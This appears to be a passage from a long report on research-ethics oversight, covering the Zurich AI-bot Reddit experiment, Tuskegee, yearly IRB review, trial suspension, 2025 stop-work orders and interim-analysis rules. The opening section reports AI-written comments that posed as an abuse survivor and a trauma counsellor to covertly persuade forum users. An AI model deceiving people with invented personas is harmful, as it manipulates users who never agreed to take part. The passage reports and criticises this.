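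The researchers defended the secrecy in comments quoted by Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They argued that earlier studies used paid volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, so the results might not apply to people who don't suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them. They also said that malicious users of AI would not ask for consent, that the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical, and that their accounts wrote 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that averages 7,000. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes their view that the study was low-risk and that its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

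The researchers' argument about consent is serious, since research ethics does sometimes allow deception. But it only justifies keeping individual users unaware, and doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret. They probably didn't ask because the moderators would have refused, as the moderators have since confirmed. The researchers would then have had to find another forum or method. The moderators point out that OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives no one, though it cannot show how people respond in a live argument.

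The researchers also told users that they had instructed the models to avoid "deception and lying about true events", as NBC Miami reported, and that a team member had read every comment before it was posted. The comments from the false survivor and the false counsellor passed both safeguards. The team members who read the comments were checking for harmful content, and they belonged to the team that wanted the experiment to succeed. They may sincerely have thought that a fictional biography in a persuasive reply was harmless.

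#### What the university did

The clearest account of the study that the committee is known to have received came from the moderators' complaint. The chair replied that the committee had investigated carefully and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no power to prevent publication and did not favour doing so, because it considered the insights important and the risks, such as trauma, minimal.

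Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and rejected the idea that it was low-risk. Nobody has measured how much distress the study caused. The harm to the forum is more evident, because its members now have reason to wonder whether they are talking to a person.

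After the moderators went public, Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish and later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university said it was investigating its review process, and the committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments.

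The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study afterwards, so the researchers were responsible, not the university. That would explain why nobody there was monitoring the study, but it also means the study ran in a forum under the university's approval number when, by the university's account, none of its staff or students worked on it. The university has not named those involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher who left is the one who received the warning. If a rule had ended the approval when the lead researcher left the institution, someone would have had to decide who was responsible before the first comment was posted.

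Even a strict committee might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that she would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards, but that she might not have predicted these personas. She thought the therapist persona would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category.

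Her first condition, if binding, would have stopped this experiment because the moderators would have said no. Nobody would have had to predict what the AI would write. If a less protective forum had agreed, the committee would have needed another safeguard, such as requiring the researchers to report the first time the AI invented a trauma and wait for a decision.

The researchers started with 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit's defences had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. The team continued with the remaining 13. Losing most of the accounts this way was a fairly clear sign that the experiment broke Reddit's rules, but nothing required the researchers to report it to the committee.

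### The Tuskegee syphilis study, 1932–72

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying untreated syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama, around Tuskegee. The study followed about 600 men, about 400 of whom had syphilis. The researchers did not tell the men their diagnosis or the purpose of the study, and let them believe they were being treated for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it.

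No ethics board approved any of this, because no rule required approval. There was also no protocol to compare the researchers' conduct against. The government panel that investigated in 1972 and 1973 found no document stating the study's original intent, and concluded that the study had been ethically unjustified from the start.

The researchers' superiors and many other doctors knew about the study, which had produced a series of articles in medical journals. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease for the Public Health Service, wrote to his superiors to object in 1966 and again in 1968. In February 1969 the Centers for Disease Control, which by then ran the study, convened a panel to decide whether to continue it.

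The members of that panel were mostly doctors, and the men in the study had no representative. They considered whether penicillin would still help men who had been infected for decades, whether it might harm them, and what science would lose if the study ended. One member, the physician Gene Stollerman, argued for treating the men. The others disagreed, and the panel recommended continuing the study. Officials then asked the county's medical society to cooperate, and it agreed, but nobody asked the men for their agreement.

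Doctors had some medical grounds for hesitating to give penicillin for late syphilis, because it cannot undo all the damage and they worried about reactions to it. Those concerns were reasons to examine each man and discuss the options with him, as a doctor would with any other patient, but they did not justify keeping him ignorant of his diagnosis.

Buxtun eventually gave the story to the press. The Associated Press published it on 25 July 1972, and the government ended the study a few months later. The members of the 1969 panel knew that the men had syphilis and were not being treated, and they could have recommended stopping the study. To protect the men, the panel had to start from their interests instead of the study's value, and it probably needed members who would have insisted on that.

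### Sorting the failures

These cases involve five kinds of failure: reviewers accepted an estimate of harm that turned out to be too low, researchers did not follow a limit or instruction they knew about, researchers changed the study beyond what the reviewers had accepted, people with important information did not pass it on in time, and people continued the study when they had reason to pause.

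| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | **Rennes:** the risk of the 50-milligram dose. **Roche:** the risk of inhaled hexamethonium, which older articles might have corrected |
| Ignored condition | **Gelsinger:** the ammonia limit and the rule for halting, according to the FDA. **Zurich:** the advice to follow the forum's rules, though it was not binding |
| Unapproved change | **Zurich:** the switch to personalised arguments, which the moderators allege. **Gelsinger:** possibly the removal of the monkey deaths from the consent form |
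| Silence | **Gelsinger:** earlier liver reactions. **Roche:** the first volunteer's cough. **Rennes:** the other volunteers and the regulator. **Zurich:** the forum and its moderators |
| Failure to stop | **Gelsinger:** after the liver reactions. **Roche:** after the cough. **Rennes:** the morning after the first man went to hospital. **Tuskegee:** the decision of 1969 |

The five cases are famous because they ended badly and became public, so the table can't show how common each failure is. It does help match remedies to failures. Better experts and longer literature searches can improve a forecast, but they won't stop a researcher from knowingly exceeding the limit. Dealing with an ignored condition or an unapproved change requires someone outside the team who can compare the study with the approved plan.

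Some of the entries could be classified differently. Roche's case counts as a wrong forecast because the board believed the evidence it had, but one could equally blame the people who compiled that evidence. The Zurich researchers "ignored a condition" only if the committee's advice counts as a condition. If the committee left them free to disagree, the fault lies partly in a system where the committee identified the main problem in advance but had no power to require changes.

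Research teams that fail to stop a study often fail to report problems too, because a team that sees no reason to pause won't see a reason to report. In Roche's study, the same person judged the cough and decided whether to tell the board and whether to dose the next volunteer. Reporting rules help in such cases only if they bring in a second person before the next dose. In Tuskegee, a panel gave the second opinion, and it knew what was happening but shared the researchers' view that the study was worth continuing.

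## Does yearly re-review catch what approval missed?

In 1969, a panel re-examined the Tuskegee study, which had begun decades earlier. Until 2019, US review boards had to re-examine almost every study they approved at least once a year. This gave them regular chances to notice risks they had underrated and to learn what the researchers had actually done. Federal investigators who looked at the practice in the 1990s, relying mainly on interviews, concluded that boards made little use of these chances. Later researchers counted how often boards renewed approvals on time, which is easier to measure than whether the renewals did any good.

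### What federal investigators found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then the General Accounting Office, investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Scientific Research* (1996) says that continuing reviews were typically "either superficial or not done at all". This judgement came from federal officials and experts whom GAO interviewed between September 1994 and December 1995. GAO's staff also examined regulations, procedures and records, but they gave no count of poor reviews, so "typically" is an informed impression. Later writers have sometimes cited this judgement as something GAO established.

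Some boards did continuing review poorly because they misunderstood what it required, and others because they were too busy. At some institutions, office staff with no scientific training checked only that the researcher had filled in the form. Boards relied on researchers' own statements and almost never verified them. GAO cited a case in which nine researchers had not told their boards about major deviations from a protocol. A board could have renewed such a study on schedule without learning about the deviations.

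GAO also thought oversight had probably made serious abuses less likely, but acknowledged there was little data on how well the regulations worked.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) examined how boards reviewed research they had already approved. The investigators spoke to representatives of about 75 boards, visited boards at six academic medical centres, attended meetings and accompanied FDA inspectors, but did not audit any board. They described continuing reviews as "often hurried and superficial", and watched one board approve several renewals in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour meeting.

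The agendas help to explain this. At the centres the investigators visited, meetings of that length covered an average of 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events. That makes 91 items, at less than two minutes each, not counting yearly renewals. Many items would have needed no discussion, but new studies did, and their number had risen by 42% in five years. Many members also thought yearly review unproductively repeated the first review unless someone had already noticed a serious problem, and some left it to the office staff.

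Reports of harm that arrived between renewals didn't help much. One official looked back over two meetings and found that members had reviewed 53 adverse-event reports, none of which led to any change.

Boards learned about ongoing research almost entirely from documents, partly because many members thought inspecting researchers was not their role. "Our job is to ensure human-subject protections upfront; we are not watchdogs," one member said. Other people did check studies, but they seldom told the boards what they found. In large trials, data monitoring committees and audit teams reported to sponsors and researchers. The FDA did not routinely tell a board when it had taken action against one of the board's researchers.

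The strongest evidence came from the Inspector General's earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, which found reasons for concern at 11 of the 20 sites it visited. In one case, researchers had implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved. Researchers had also started a study without making the changes to the consent document that the board required, and had continued a study for six weeks after the board suspended it. Twenty sites are too few to establish a national rate. A yearly report that gives the number of participants should reveal the excess implants, if the researcher reports the number honestly and somebody compares it with the approved number.

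The Inspector General's overview report, also titled *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), includes responses to the drafts. The Association of American Medical Colleges and the Applied Research Ethics National Association, which represented people who worked with review boards, thought some of the wording was alarmist and went further than the methods could support. They also feared that more active continuing review would undermine trust between boards and researchers.

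The complaint about methods is partly fair. The investigators spoke to about 75 boards out of an estimated 3,000 to 5,000, and the six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so their agendas were probably longer than most. The investigators said they were not claiming widespread abuse. The objection about trust is weaker. Boards need researchers to confide in them, and a board that treats every researcher as a suspect may hear less. But the device trials show that some researchers ignored their boards' decisions, and a board that never checks cannot tell those researchers from the careful ones. The Inspector General replied that trust is vital but not enough.

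In April 2000 the office published a follow-up, *Protecting Human Research Subjects*, which checked progress on its recommendations but did not examine the boards again. Enforcement had increased sharply. OHRP's predecessor, the Office for Protection from Research Risks, had investigated one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998. Between June 1998 and March 2000 it visited ten, and it made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research. The FDA's routine inspections of boards rose from 213 in the 1997 fiscal year to 336 in 1999. NIH had begun to expect monitoring committees to send boards summaries of adverse events, and the FDA had started telling boards about researchers' misconduct. Even so, according to the follow-up, continuing review was still a low priority at many boards.

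The Inspector General listed the full annual review of approved protocols among the requirements to eliminate or lessen, because it wanted boards to have more discretion over how they spent their time. It also wanted boards to check occasionally how researchers were actually obtaining consent. The government eventually acted on the first idea, but it did not require the consent checks.

### How often approval lapses

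It is easier to count late re-reviews than to identify superficial ones. *Lapse in Institutional Review Board Continuing Review Approval* (Tsan and Nguyen, 2015) used Veterans Affairs audits from 2010 to 2013 to examine how often approval ran out and what researchers did next. Each year, approval had lapsed in 6% to 7% of the protocols that needed re-review. Fewer than 0.20% of investigators continued without permission, not counting work that boards had allowed to continue for the participants' benefit.

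Lapses in board approval did not improve between 2010 and 2013, although the department sent every facility its results each year. Over the same period, the share of staff with lapsed training fell from 5.86% to 1.64%, and the share without a current, approved description of their duties fell from 7.65% to 0.65%.

Most of the lapses came from a minority of facilities. In an average year, about 60% of facilities had no lapses, while about 20% had lapses in more than a tenth of their protocols. Ten facilities passed that level in at least three of the four years. Facilities that used a university's board did no better or worse than those that used the department's own, so Tsan and Nguyen thought lapses were probably common elsewhere too.

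*Improving Rates of Lapse in IRB Continuing Reviews* describes ten Veterans Affairs facilities that had to adopt remedial plans after their lapse rates had been above the national average for three years in a row. Eight improved markedly, and the two that did not improve had not fully carried out their plans. The most effective measures included tracking expiry dates, warning researchers at least 60 days ahead and following up until the application arrived. Facilities with very high rates might have improved somewhat anyway, but the contrast with the two that didn't follow through suggests that the plans helped.

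The same department also audits research on animals, which a separate committee must review every year. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, reported that 47.2% of researchers whose approval had lapsed in 2012 continued their work, and that this share fell to 7.4% in 2015. The 2012 figure is more than 200 times the 0.20% for research on people, mostly because the denominators differ. The animal percentages are shares of lapsed protocols, whereas the 0.20% is almost certainly a share of all protocols that needed re-review.

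The size of the programme makes it fairly clear that a rate between zero and 0.20% has a denominator much larger than the number of lapses. Auditors examined 4,249 human protocols in 2012, and about 80% of them, or around 3,400, needed re-review. If 6% to 7% of those lapsed, there were between 200 and 240 lapses, and even one researcher carrying on after a lapse would have been more than 0.4% of them. The table gives the figures on the same basis.

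| | Human research, each year 2010–13 | Animal research, 2012 | Animal research, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols with lapsed approval | 6–7% | 53 of 1,286 (4.1%) | 27 of 982 (2.7%) |
| Work continued without permission, as a share of all protocols | Under 0.20% | 25 of 1,286 (1.9%) | 2 of 982 (0.2%) |
| Work continued without permission, as a share of lapsed protocols | About 3% at most | 25 of 53 (47.2%) | 2 of 27 (7.4%) |

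The comparison is still approximate, because the human figures leave out protocols that did not need re-review, while the animal figures include every protocol audited. Among researchers whose approval had lapsed in 2012, those studying animals were at least 15 times as likely to continue their work as those studying people. By 2015 the gap was much smaller and, with only two cases, may have been due to chance.

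Tsan and colleagues think sending facilities their results may partly explain the improvement in animal research. That is plausible, but human research facilities also received their results, and their lapse rate stayed the same. The audits don't explain why animal researchers were initially so much more willing to continue. They may have taken the deadline less seriously, or found it hard to interrupt an experiment when the animals were partway through it.

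The figures for human studies are the best evidence that an expiry date works. Around 97% or more of lapsed studies seem to have stopped, apart from work that was in participants' interests. Auditors can check this fairly reliably by comparing the dates of consent forms and study visits with the date approval expired. But a lapse doesn't show whether a study has become dangerous, so the rule can stop a safe study over a late form while a risky one that files on time continues.

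### What the 2018 revision changed

The revised Common Rule, which took general effect on 21 January 2019, ended compulsory yearly review for two large groups of studies. According to UC Merced's *Revised Common Rule Implementation*, the first is most studies that qualify for expedited review, which carry no more than minimal risk. The second is studies at any level of risk that have finished working with participants and are only analysing data or collecting follow-up results from participants' ordinary medical care.

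The case for the change was that the reviews took time and protected few people. Iowa State University's *2018 Common Rule Updates to Continuing Review* (2023) says yearly review of many minimal-risk studies "may not meaningfully enhance protection". That is a reasonable judgement about an anonymous interview study that has asked the same questions for three years, and it is close to what the Inspector General had recommended two decades earlier. UC Merced goes further, claiming that the change reduces the burden "without impact to the human subjects", which nobody had shown.

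The main objection is that "minimal risk" is a prediction the board makes at approval. Some studies will turn out riskier than the board thought, and others will change as they go on. Board officials in the 1998 inquiry used the term "protocol creep" for changes in which the number of participants, the dose or something else gradually goes beyond what the board approved. Researchers must still report problems and seek approval for changes, but without an expiry date, many can stay silent for years without consequence.

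As a safeguard, the revision lets a board keep yearly review for a particular study if it documents its reasons. University of Oregon's *Continuing Review Changes* says that a board may also decide to require it later, after an amendment, a report of an event or new findings about the study's procedures or participants. The board may come across new findings by itself, but amendments and event reports come from the researchers, so the safeguard is weakest for the studies that most need it, those whose researchers don't report problems.

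Some institutions have kept a lighter check than a full progress report. UW-Milwaukee's *Continuing Review* describes a yearly request for an email saying whether the study is still going on. This could help the board find studies that have been abandoned or whose lead researcher has left, as long as someone follows up when no reply comes. But an email confirming that a study is active gives the board no reason to look at it again.

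The revision has clearly reduced the amount of reviewing, even though the FDA kept its yearly minimum. Stacey Kusterbeck reports in Clinician.com on Tsan's analysis of 107 to 109 Veterans Affairs facilities between 2016 and 2024. The number of exempt studies rose by 259%, and the number of protocols that needed continuing review fell by 44%. Tsan says that exemption saves researchers and boards a lot of time. These figures don't show whether the boards used that time on the riskier studies that still need yearly review.

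They also don't show whether participants are any less safe. In the audits that Tsan and Puglisi analysed, serious unanticipated events related to research did not become more frequent in 2019, 2020 or 2021. This is mildly reassuring, but such events were always rare, and most probably occurred in higher-risk trials that the revision did not affect. Any harm from the revision would more likely involve outdated consent forms, poor handling of private data or upset participants whose complaints nobody passed on, none of which would appear in counts of serious medical events.

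### The missing evidence about boards

The lack of evidence about yearly review is part of a larger gap in evidence about review boards. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 registered boards in the United States as of April 2021, run by about 1,800 organisations. This is far below the 2014 estimate of 6,000, perhaps because the two figures count different things. From fiscal year 2010 to 2021, the FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year. OHRP completed about seven inspections a year, which reached less than 1% of the boards it oversees.

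OHRP examines more evidence in each inspection than the FDA does. An FDA inspection samples up to three protocols, along with minutes, procedures and membership lists. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two board meetings. FDA inspectors found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of inspections. OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections, though it completed only 29 in 12 years. The FDA's 4% leaves out lesser violations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the large gap is a reason not to treat a clean result from a brief inspection as proof that a board works well.

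Neither agency could be sure that it was choosing the right boards to inspect. Both consider how many protocols a board reviews, but some of the registry data are wrong. One organisation with eight boards had entered the combined total for all eight under each board, which made every board look much busier than it was.

Even an accurate inspection mostly shows whether a board follows the rules. The problems the FDA cited most often in its formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect participants, although the Inspector General had called for performance measures in 1998 and a presidential commission had recommended something similar in 2011.

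GAO accepted that this is hard to do, because there is no validated measure and a board is only one of several protections, alongside the sponsor, the institution and the researchers. Officials revising the Common Rule considered requiring researchers to report adverse events to a central federal database, which OHRP thought could have been used to compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data would support general conclusions.

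GAO listed some indirect methods, such as surveying participants, having outside experts observe board meetings, and giving boards invented protocols to see whether they notice the ethical problems. It had already tried something similar in an undercover investigation reported in 2009, when it sent a protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, which are not part of any research institution. One approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the method does test a board's judgement directly. A similar test of continuing review might give a board an invented progress report with, say, more participants than the protocol allows. This could measure whether boards read renewals carefully, but not how often researchers leave out important facts.

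HHS asked its Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) for advice, and the committee replied on 19 October 2023. Drawing on academic work, SACHRP (2023) suggested defining a good board as one whose well-trained and well-supported members deliberate carefully about proposed and ongoing research in ways that protect participants without imposing excessive burdens on researchers. For the short term, it recommended relying on existing inspections, accreditation, certification and training. It acknowledged that these are proxies, since a well-trained board can still be overworked, and that only a small share of boards undergo accreditation or something similar. It also called for more money for inspections and for research into how to measure effectiveness.

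The committee was open about the limits of its proposals, but its short-term advice largely returns to the methods that GAO had found inadequate, and is mostly about how boards are organised. Of the standards the committee considered, participants' own experience of research is the closest to an outcome, but the committee judged that a board only partly influences it.

GAO's web page for the 2023 report tracks its four recommendations, with entries up to December 2025. GAO closed the recommendation on effectiveness as implemented because HHS consulted the committee, other agencies and professional groups, and held a public meeting in October 2024 at which experts discussed four ways to measure effectiveness. GAO also notes that HHS did not adopt any new approach. The recommendation asked the agencies to examine approaches and implement them "as appropriate", so GAO can reasonably say that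 they met its terms, but the question that prompted it remains open.

The FDA has done more than OHRP to act on the recommendations about inspections. In 2024 the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. To inspect every board that often, it would need to do more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times its current number. It did 336 in 1999, after the Inspector General's warnings, though each inspection now covers more. OHRP has been developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect and has told GAO that staff cuts are slowing this work.

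### What a yearly review can and cannot catch

Yearly review often comes too late. The harm in the TGN1412, Rennes and hexamethonium studies developed within hours or days of a dose, and the Reddit experiment finished less than a year after its review. Jesse Gelsinger's trial had been running for about two years, so yearly review could have mattered, but only if the researchers reported the earlier liver reactions accurately.

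Yearly review is better suited to slower changes, such as poor recruitment or a new treatment that makes it wrong to keep giving some patients a placebo. In the 1998 inquiry, some board officials worried that they weren't getting enough up-to-date information about new treatments to judge whether placebos were still justified. No board could have known about such a treatment at approval, and researchers who want to finish their trial may be slow to raise it, but a yearly meeting makes the board ask.

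At a yearly re-review, a board presumes that the study still meets the criteria, so it is less likely to discover that its first decision was wrong. The committees that oversee animal research at Veterans Affairs use a different schedule. On the first and second anniversaries of approval, they may check a standard form with basic information. Before the third, they must review the whole protocol again as if it were new. This concentrates their effort on one serious review instead of three shallow ones. Tsan and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of review in their data, so there is no evidence yet that the full reviews catch more. A similar schedule might suit long, higher-risk studies on people, though three years would be too long to wait if the full review replaced the yearly check.

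Yearly review is most dependable at forcing a stop and a fresh decision, since the lapse figures suggest that most researchers respect the expiry date. The usefulness of that decision depends on what the board knows by then, and most of that comes from the researchers.

Yearly review also misses studies that were never submitted for approval, because they have no approval to expire. One board in the 1998 inquiry looked for such studies with computer searches of published research, and found researchers who had not submitted theirs.

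## What should happen when a problem is found midway?

A board that finds a problem during a study can withdraw its approval, or it can slow the study, change it or watch it more closely. Its choice should depend partly on what would happen to the people already enrolled if the study stopped.

### Suspension and termination

The Common Rule lets a board temporarily suspend or permanently terminate its approval if the researchers are not following the board's requirements or if participants have suffered unexpected serious harm associated with the study. HHS considers suspension appropriate when a serious issue has just come up and the board is still investigating. FDA regulations give boards the same power, and the FDA can also put a drug trial on hold itself.

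The board must promptly report a suspension or termination, with its reasons, to the researcher, the institution's officials, the funding agency and OHRP. HHS leaves the board to consider whether and when to tell participants about a suspension, because early information may be incomplete. But waiting for complete information is risky if participants are due another dose, as they were in the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474.

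When each hospital in a trial relies on its own board, a board can stop the trial only at its own hospital. If a board in Denver suspends a trial because the drug is injuring people, patients in Boston can go on taking it until their own board, the sponsor or the FDA acts. A central board that covers every hospital can stop the trial at one hospital or all of them.

Neither ground clearly covers a harmless study that is no longer useful, such as one that cannot recruit enough people to answer its question. A board can refuse to renew such a study, but since 2019 many low-risk studies have had no renewal date.

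When a board ends its approval of a study, HHS wants it to have procedures for protecting the people already enrolled. The board, the researcher and the patients' doctors may decide together that participants should keep receiving the study treatment, transfer to another institution in the study, or move to ordinary care. The decision depends on what is best for the participants, as it does when approval lapses. Researchers should continue to collect data, especially on safety, from anyone who stays on the treatment.

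### Measures short of stopping

| Measure | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Halting enrolment | Keeps new people away from the risk | People already enrolled remain exposed |
| Informing participants | Lets each person reconsider whether to stay | An uncertain warning may lead some to give up a treatment that is helping them |
| Tightening monitoring | Detects harm sooner | Helps only if the harm develops slowly and doctors can treat it |
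| Changing the protocol | Can remove the cause, for example by lowering the dose | Researchers need some idea of the cause, and the change may make the results harder to interpret |

These measures work best together, as the researcher and the board used them after the liver injury in the invented arthritis trial. Halting enrolment is most effective when each person receives the drug only once, as in the study in which Ellen Roche died. In a trial where people take a tablet every day for two years, halting enrolment does not protect those already taking it.

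A board can reasonably take these steps on weaker evidence than it would need for termination, because they do less harm if the concern turns out to be unfounded. But it might ask for more monitoring just to avoid the unpleasant decision to stop a study that ought to end.

### How stopping can harm participants

Stopping a study can end its risks, but participants may depend on it. In Democracy Now!'s *Patients “Abandoned”*, the bioethicist Ruth Faden said that a trial is often a cancer patient's only source of treatment. She also described people with experimental devices implanted, who cannot remove them themselves and rely on regular check-ups to know that they are still healthy.

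Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad (2026), in *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency*, describe other harms. People who abruptly stop taking a drug for addiction or mental illness may have withdrawal symptoms. Interrupting treatment for an infection can lead to drug resistance. A patient who receives half a course may get no benefit from it and still be ineligible for later trials, because the earlier drug could confuse those trials' results.

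Researchers can prevent much of this by winding the trial down in an orderly way: tapering doses, removing devices, doing final safety checks, arranging other care and explaining to participants what has happened. The wind-down takes staff and money for weeks or months after the decision to stop. It matters at least as much when researchers stop a trial because the drug is dangerous, since everyone who took the drug may need checking.

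### The 2025 stop-work orders

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign development aid, and within days clinical trials funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) received stop-work orders. The stated purpose of the pause was to review whether programmes were efficient and fitted US foreign policy, so the orders had nothing to do with the safety of any particular trial.

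The best-documented case is a trial of vaginal rings in the United States, South Africa and Zimbabwe, part of MATRIX, a programme to develop HIV prevention products for women. The researchers were testing placebo rings before adding any drug. According to GHTC (2026), a coalition that advocates for global health research, women in South Africa and Zimbabwe still had the rings in their bodies when the order to stop all work arrived. USAID refused the researchers' request for a temporary waiver to continue the trial and the necessary follow-up, so the researchers used their institutions' resources to contact the women, remove the rings and provide follow-up care. They also had to counter rumours that the products were unsafe.

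The placebo rings were probably less dangerous than an experimental drug would have been, and GHTC does not report any injuries. But the order forbade the work needed to end the trial safely, and the women got that care because their researchers found another way to pay for it.

GHTC also reports that the order interrupted a University of Oxford trial of two malaria vaccines. It was a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them, so the volunteers' safety depends on close follow-up.

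Some aid work continued under exceptions. *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention*, a study of HIV services in four African countries, describes a limited waiver for testing, treatment and preventing mother-to-child transmission. At least one trial also received a humanitarian waiver that let its researchers continue caring for enrolled participants, so the refusal in the ring trial was not inevitable.

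The overall scale is much less certain. In *USAID-Funded Clinical Trials Affected by the Trump Administration's Stop-Work Order* (2025), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Zeldes, Dudzik and Steinbrook searched two trial registries and identified 32 trials in 25 countries that the orders had probably affected, with up to 94,150 participants. They confirmed the effect in 13 of the trials.

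The 94,150 is the sum of actual and planned enrolments, not the number of people whose treatment stopped. One school health programme in Zambia accounts for 28,700 of the total, and child health and nutrition programmes together account for 45%. Other trials on the list were smaller but carried a more obvious risk if interrupted, such as a trial of shorter tuberculosis treatment in 860 children.

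Zeldes and colleagues received full answers about eight trials, and only one reported a safety problem. That trial had been providing food in schools, and people who feared its cancellation mobbed some sites for food, though there were no serious injuries. The other seven trials had barely started enrolling or had reached data analysis, so they were unlikely to report much harm. No respondent agreed to be named, and the orders had restricted what researchers could say. There is strong evidence that the government broke its obligations to participants, but no reliable count of how many people were hurt.

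In the United States, the National Institutes of Health also terminated grants for trials. An analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that 383 of 11,008 trials lost funding between 28 February and 15 August 2025, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The terminations affected more than 74,000 enrolled participants. About 36% of the trials that lost funding had finished collecting data, so their loss was mainly scientific, but 43 had stopped recruiting and were still active. In one trial, 21 new mothers lost free phone and video support from doulas, who help women around childbirth, according to Science News' *Clinical trials face uncertain futures amid Trump cuts*.

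Critics based their objections on duties that researchers and funders had already accepted. Faden emphasised the duty to minimise harm and the promises that researchers make in return for the risks volunteers take. Zeldes and colleagues cited the Declaration of Helsinki, which does not allow national laws to reduce its protections for participants. They also cited guidance from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that researchers who stop a trial should explain why and arrange follow-up and alternative treatment. According to Boston University, an article by adolescent health researchers objected that nobody tells participants that politics or funding could end their studies, which casts doubt on whether their consent is fully informed.

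A government is entitled to change what it pays for, and none of these duties requires it to fund a trial forever. The strongest objections are to the way it stopped. The government could have halted enrolment at once and paid for a few months of care for people already enrolled, which would still have saved most of the money.

Reversing an order to halt a trial does not undo its effects either. The AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, notes that researchers have to restock drugs and devices before restarting, and that participants leave in the meantime.

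### Data monitoring committees

The people running a trial often should not be the ones to decide whether its results justify stopping. In many trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is receiving the drug, because knowing could influence how they report symptoms. This means they cannot compare the two groups. Large trials with serious outcomes often have a data monitoring committee, a small independent panel of doctors and at least one statistician. While the trial is running, the committee reviews each group's results at planned intervals and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision.

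A committee may recommend stopping a trial because the treatment is causing harm, because it works so well that giving anyone a placebo is no longer fair, or because the trial has little chance of producing a useful answer, which is known as futility.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why someone needs to see the combined results. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppress the irregular beats. In 1989, after the trial had followed patients for ten months on average, 56 of the 730 taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The trial stopped testing both drugs. A doctor with 20 patients on these drugs would have seen one or two deaths on average, which is hardly surprising after heart attacks. The totals clearly met OHRP's test for an unanticipated problem, though no single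 report would have.

### Why frequent looking needs stricter thresholds

Committees have to look at the results often enough to catch harm early, but each look makes it more likely that they will mistake a chance difference for a real one. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That threshold is meant for a single test at the end of the study.

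Suppose a trial compares a useless but harmless drug with a placebo in two equal groups, so each death is equally likely to occur in either group. The committee checks the results after every 40 deaths, up to 200. At each check there is a 5% chance that the difference will appear significant. The chance of at least one false alarm in the five checks is about 14%. It would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the checks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier deaths. With ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

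Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published one of the most widely used rules in 1979. The table applies it to the same trial, using the standard approximation. Each pair of numbers is the smallest imbalance in deaths between the two groups that would count as significant.

| Deaths so far | Usual 5% test at every look | Chance of a false alarm by this look | O'Brien–Fleming rule | Its threshold at this look |
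|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 5% | 35 to 5 | 0.0005% |
| 80 | 49 to 31 | 8% | 55 to 25 | 0.13% |
| 120 | 71 to 49 | 11% | 75 to 45 | 0.84% |
| 160 | 93 to 67 | 13% | 95 to 65 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 114 to 86 | 14% | 115 to 85 | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a difference of 30 deaths between the groups at every look, which is overwhelming after 40 total deaths but modest after 200. The final requirement is almost the same as in a trial with no early looks, so checking early barely reduces the trial's chance of detecting a real difference.

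Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. It would stop this trial after 40 deaths if they split 28 to 12, but would require a split of 118 to 82 at the end. A trial that finished at 115 to 85 would therefore succeed under O'Brien–Fleming and fail under Pocock. Pocock's rule is better at stopping early, but trials that stop as soon as the drug seems to work tend to exaggerate its benefit, because they have often stopped when chance made the drug look better than it is.

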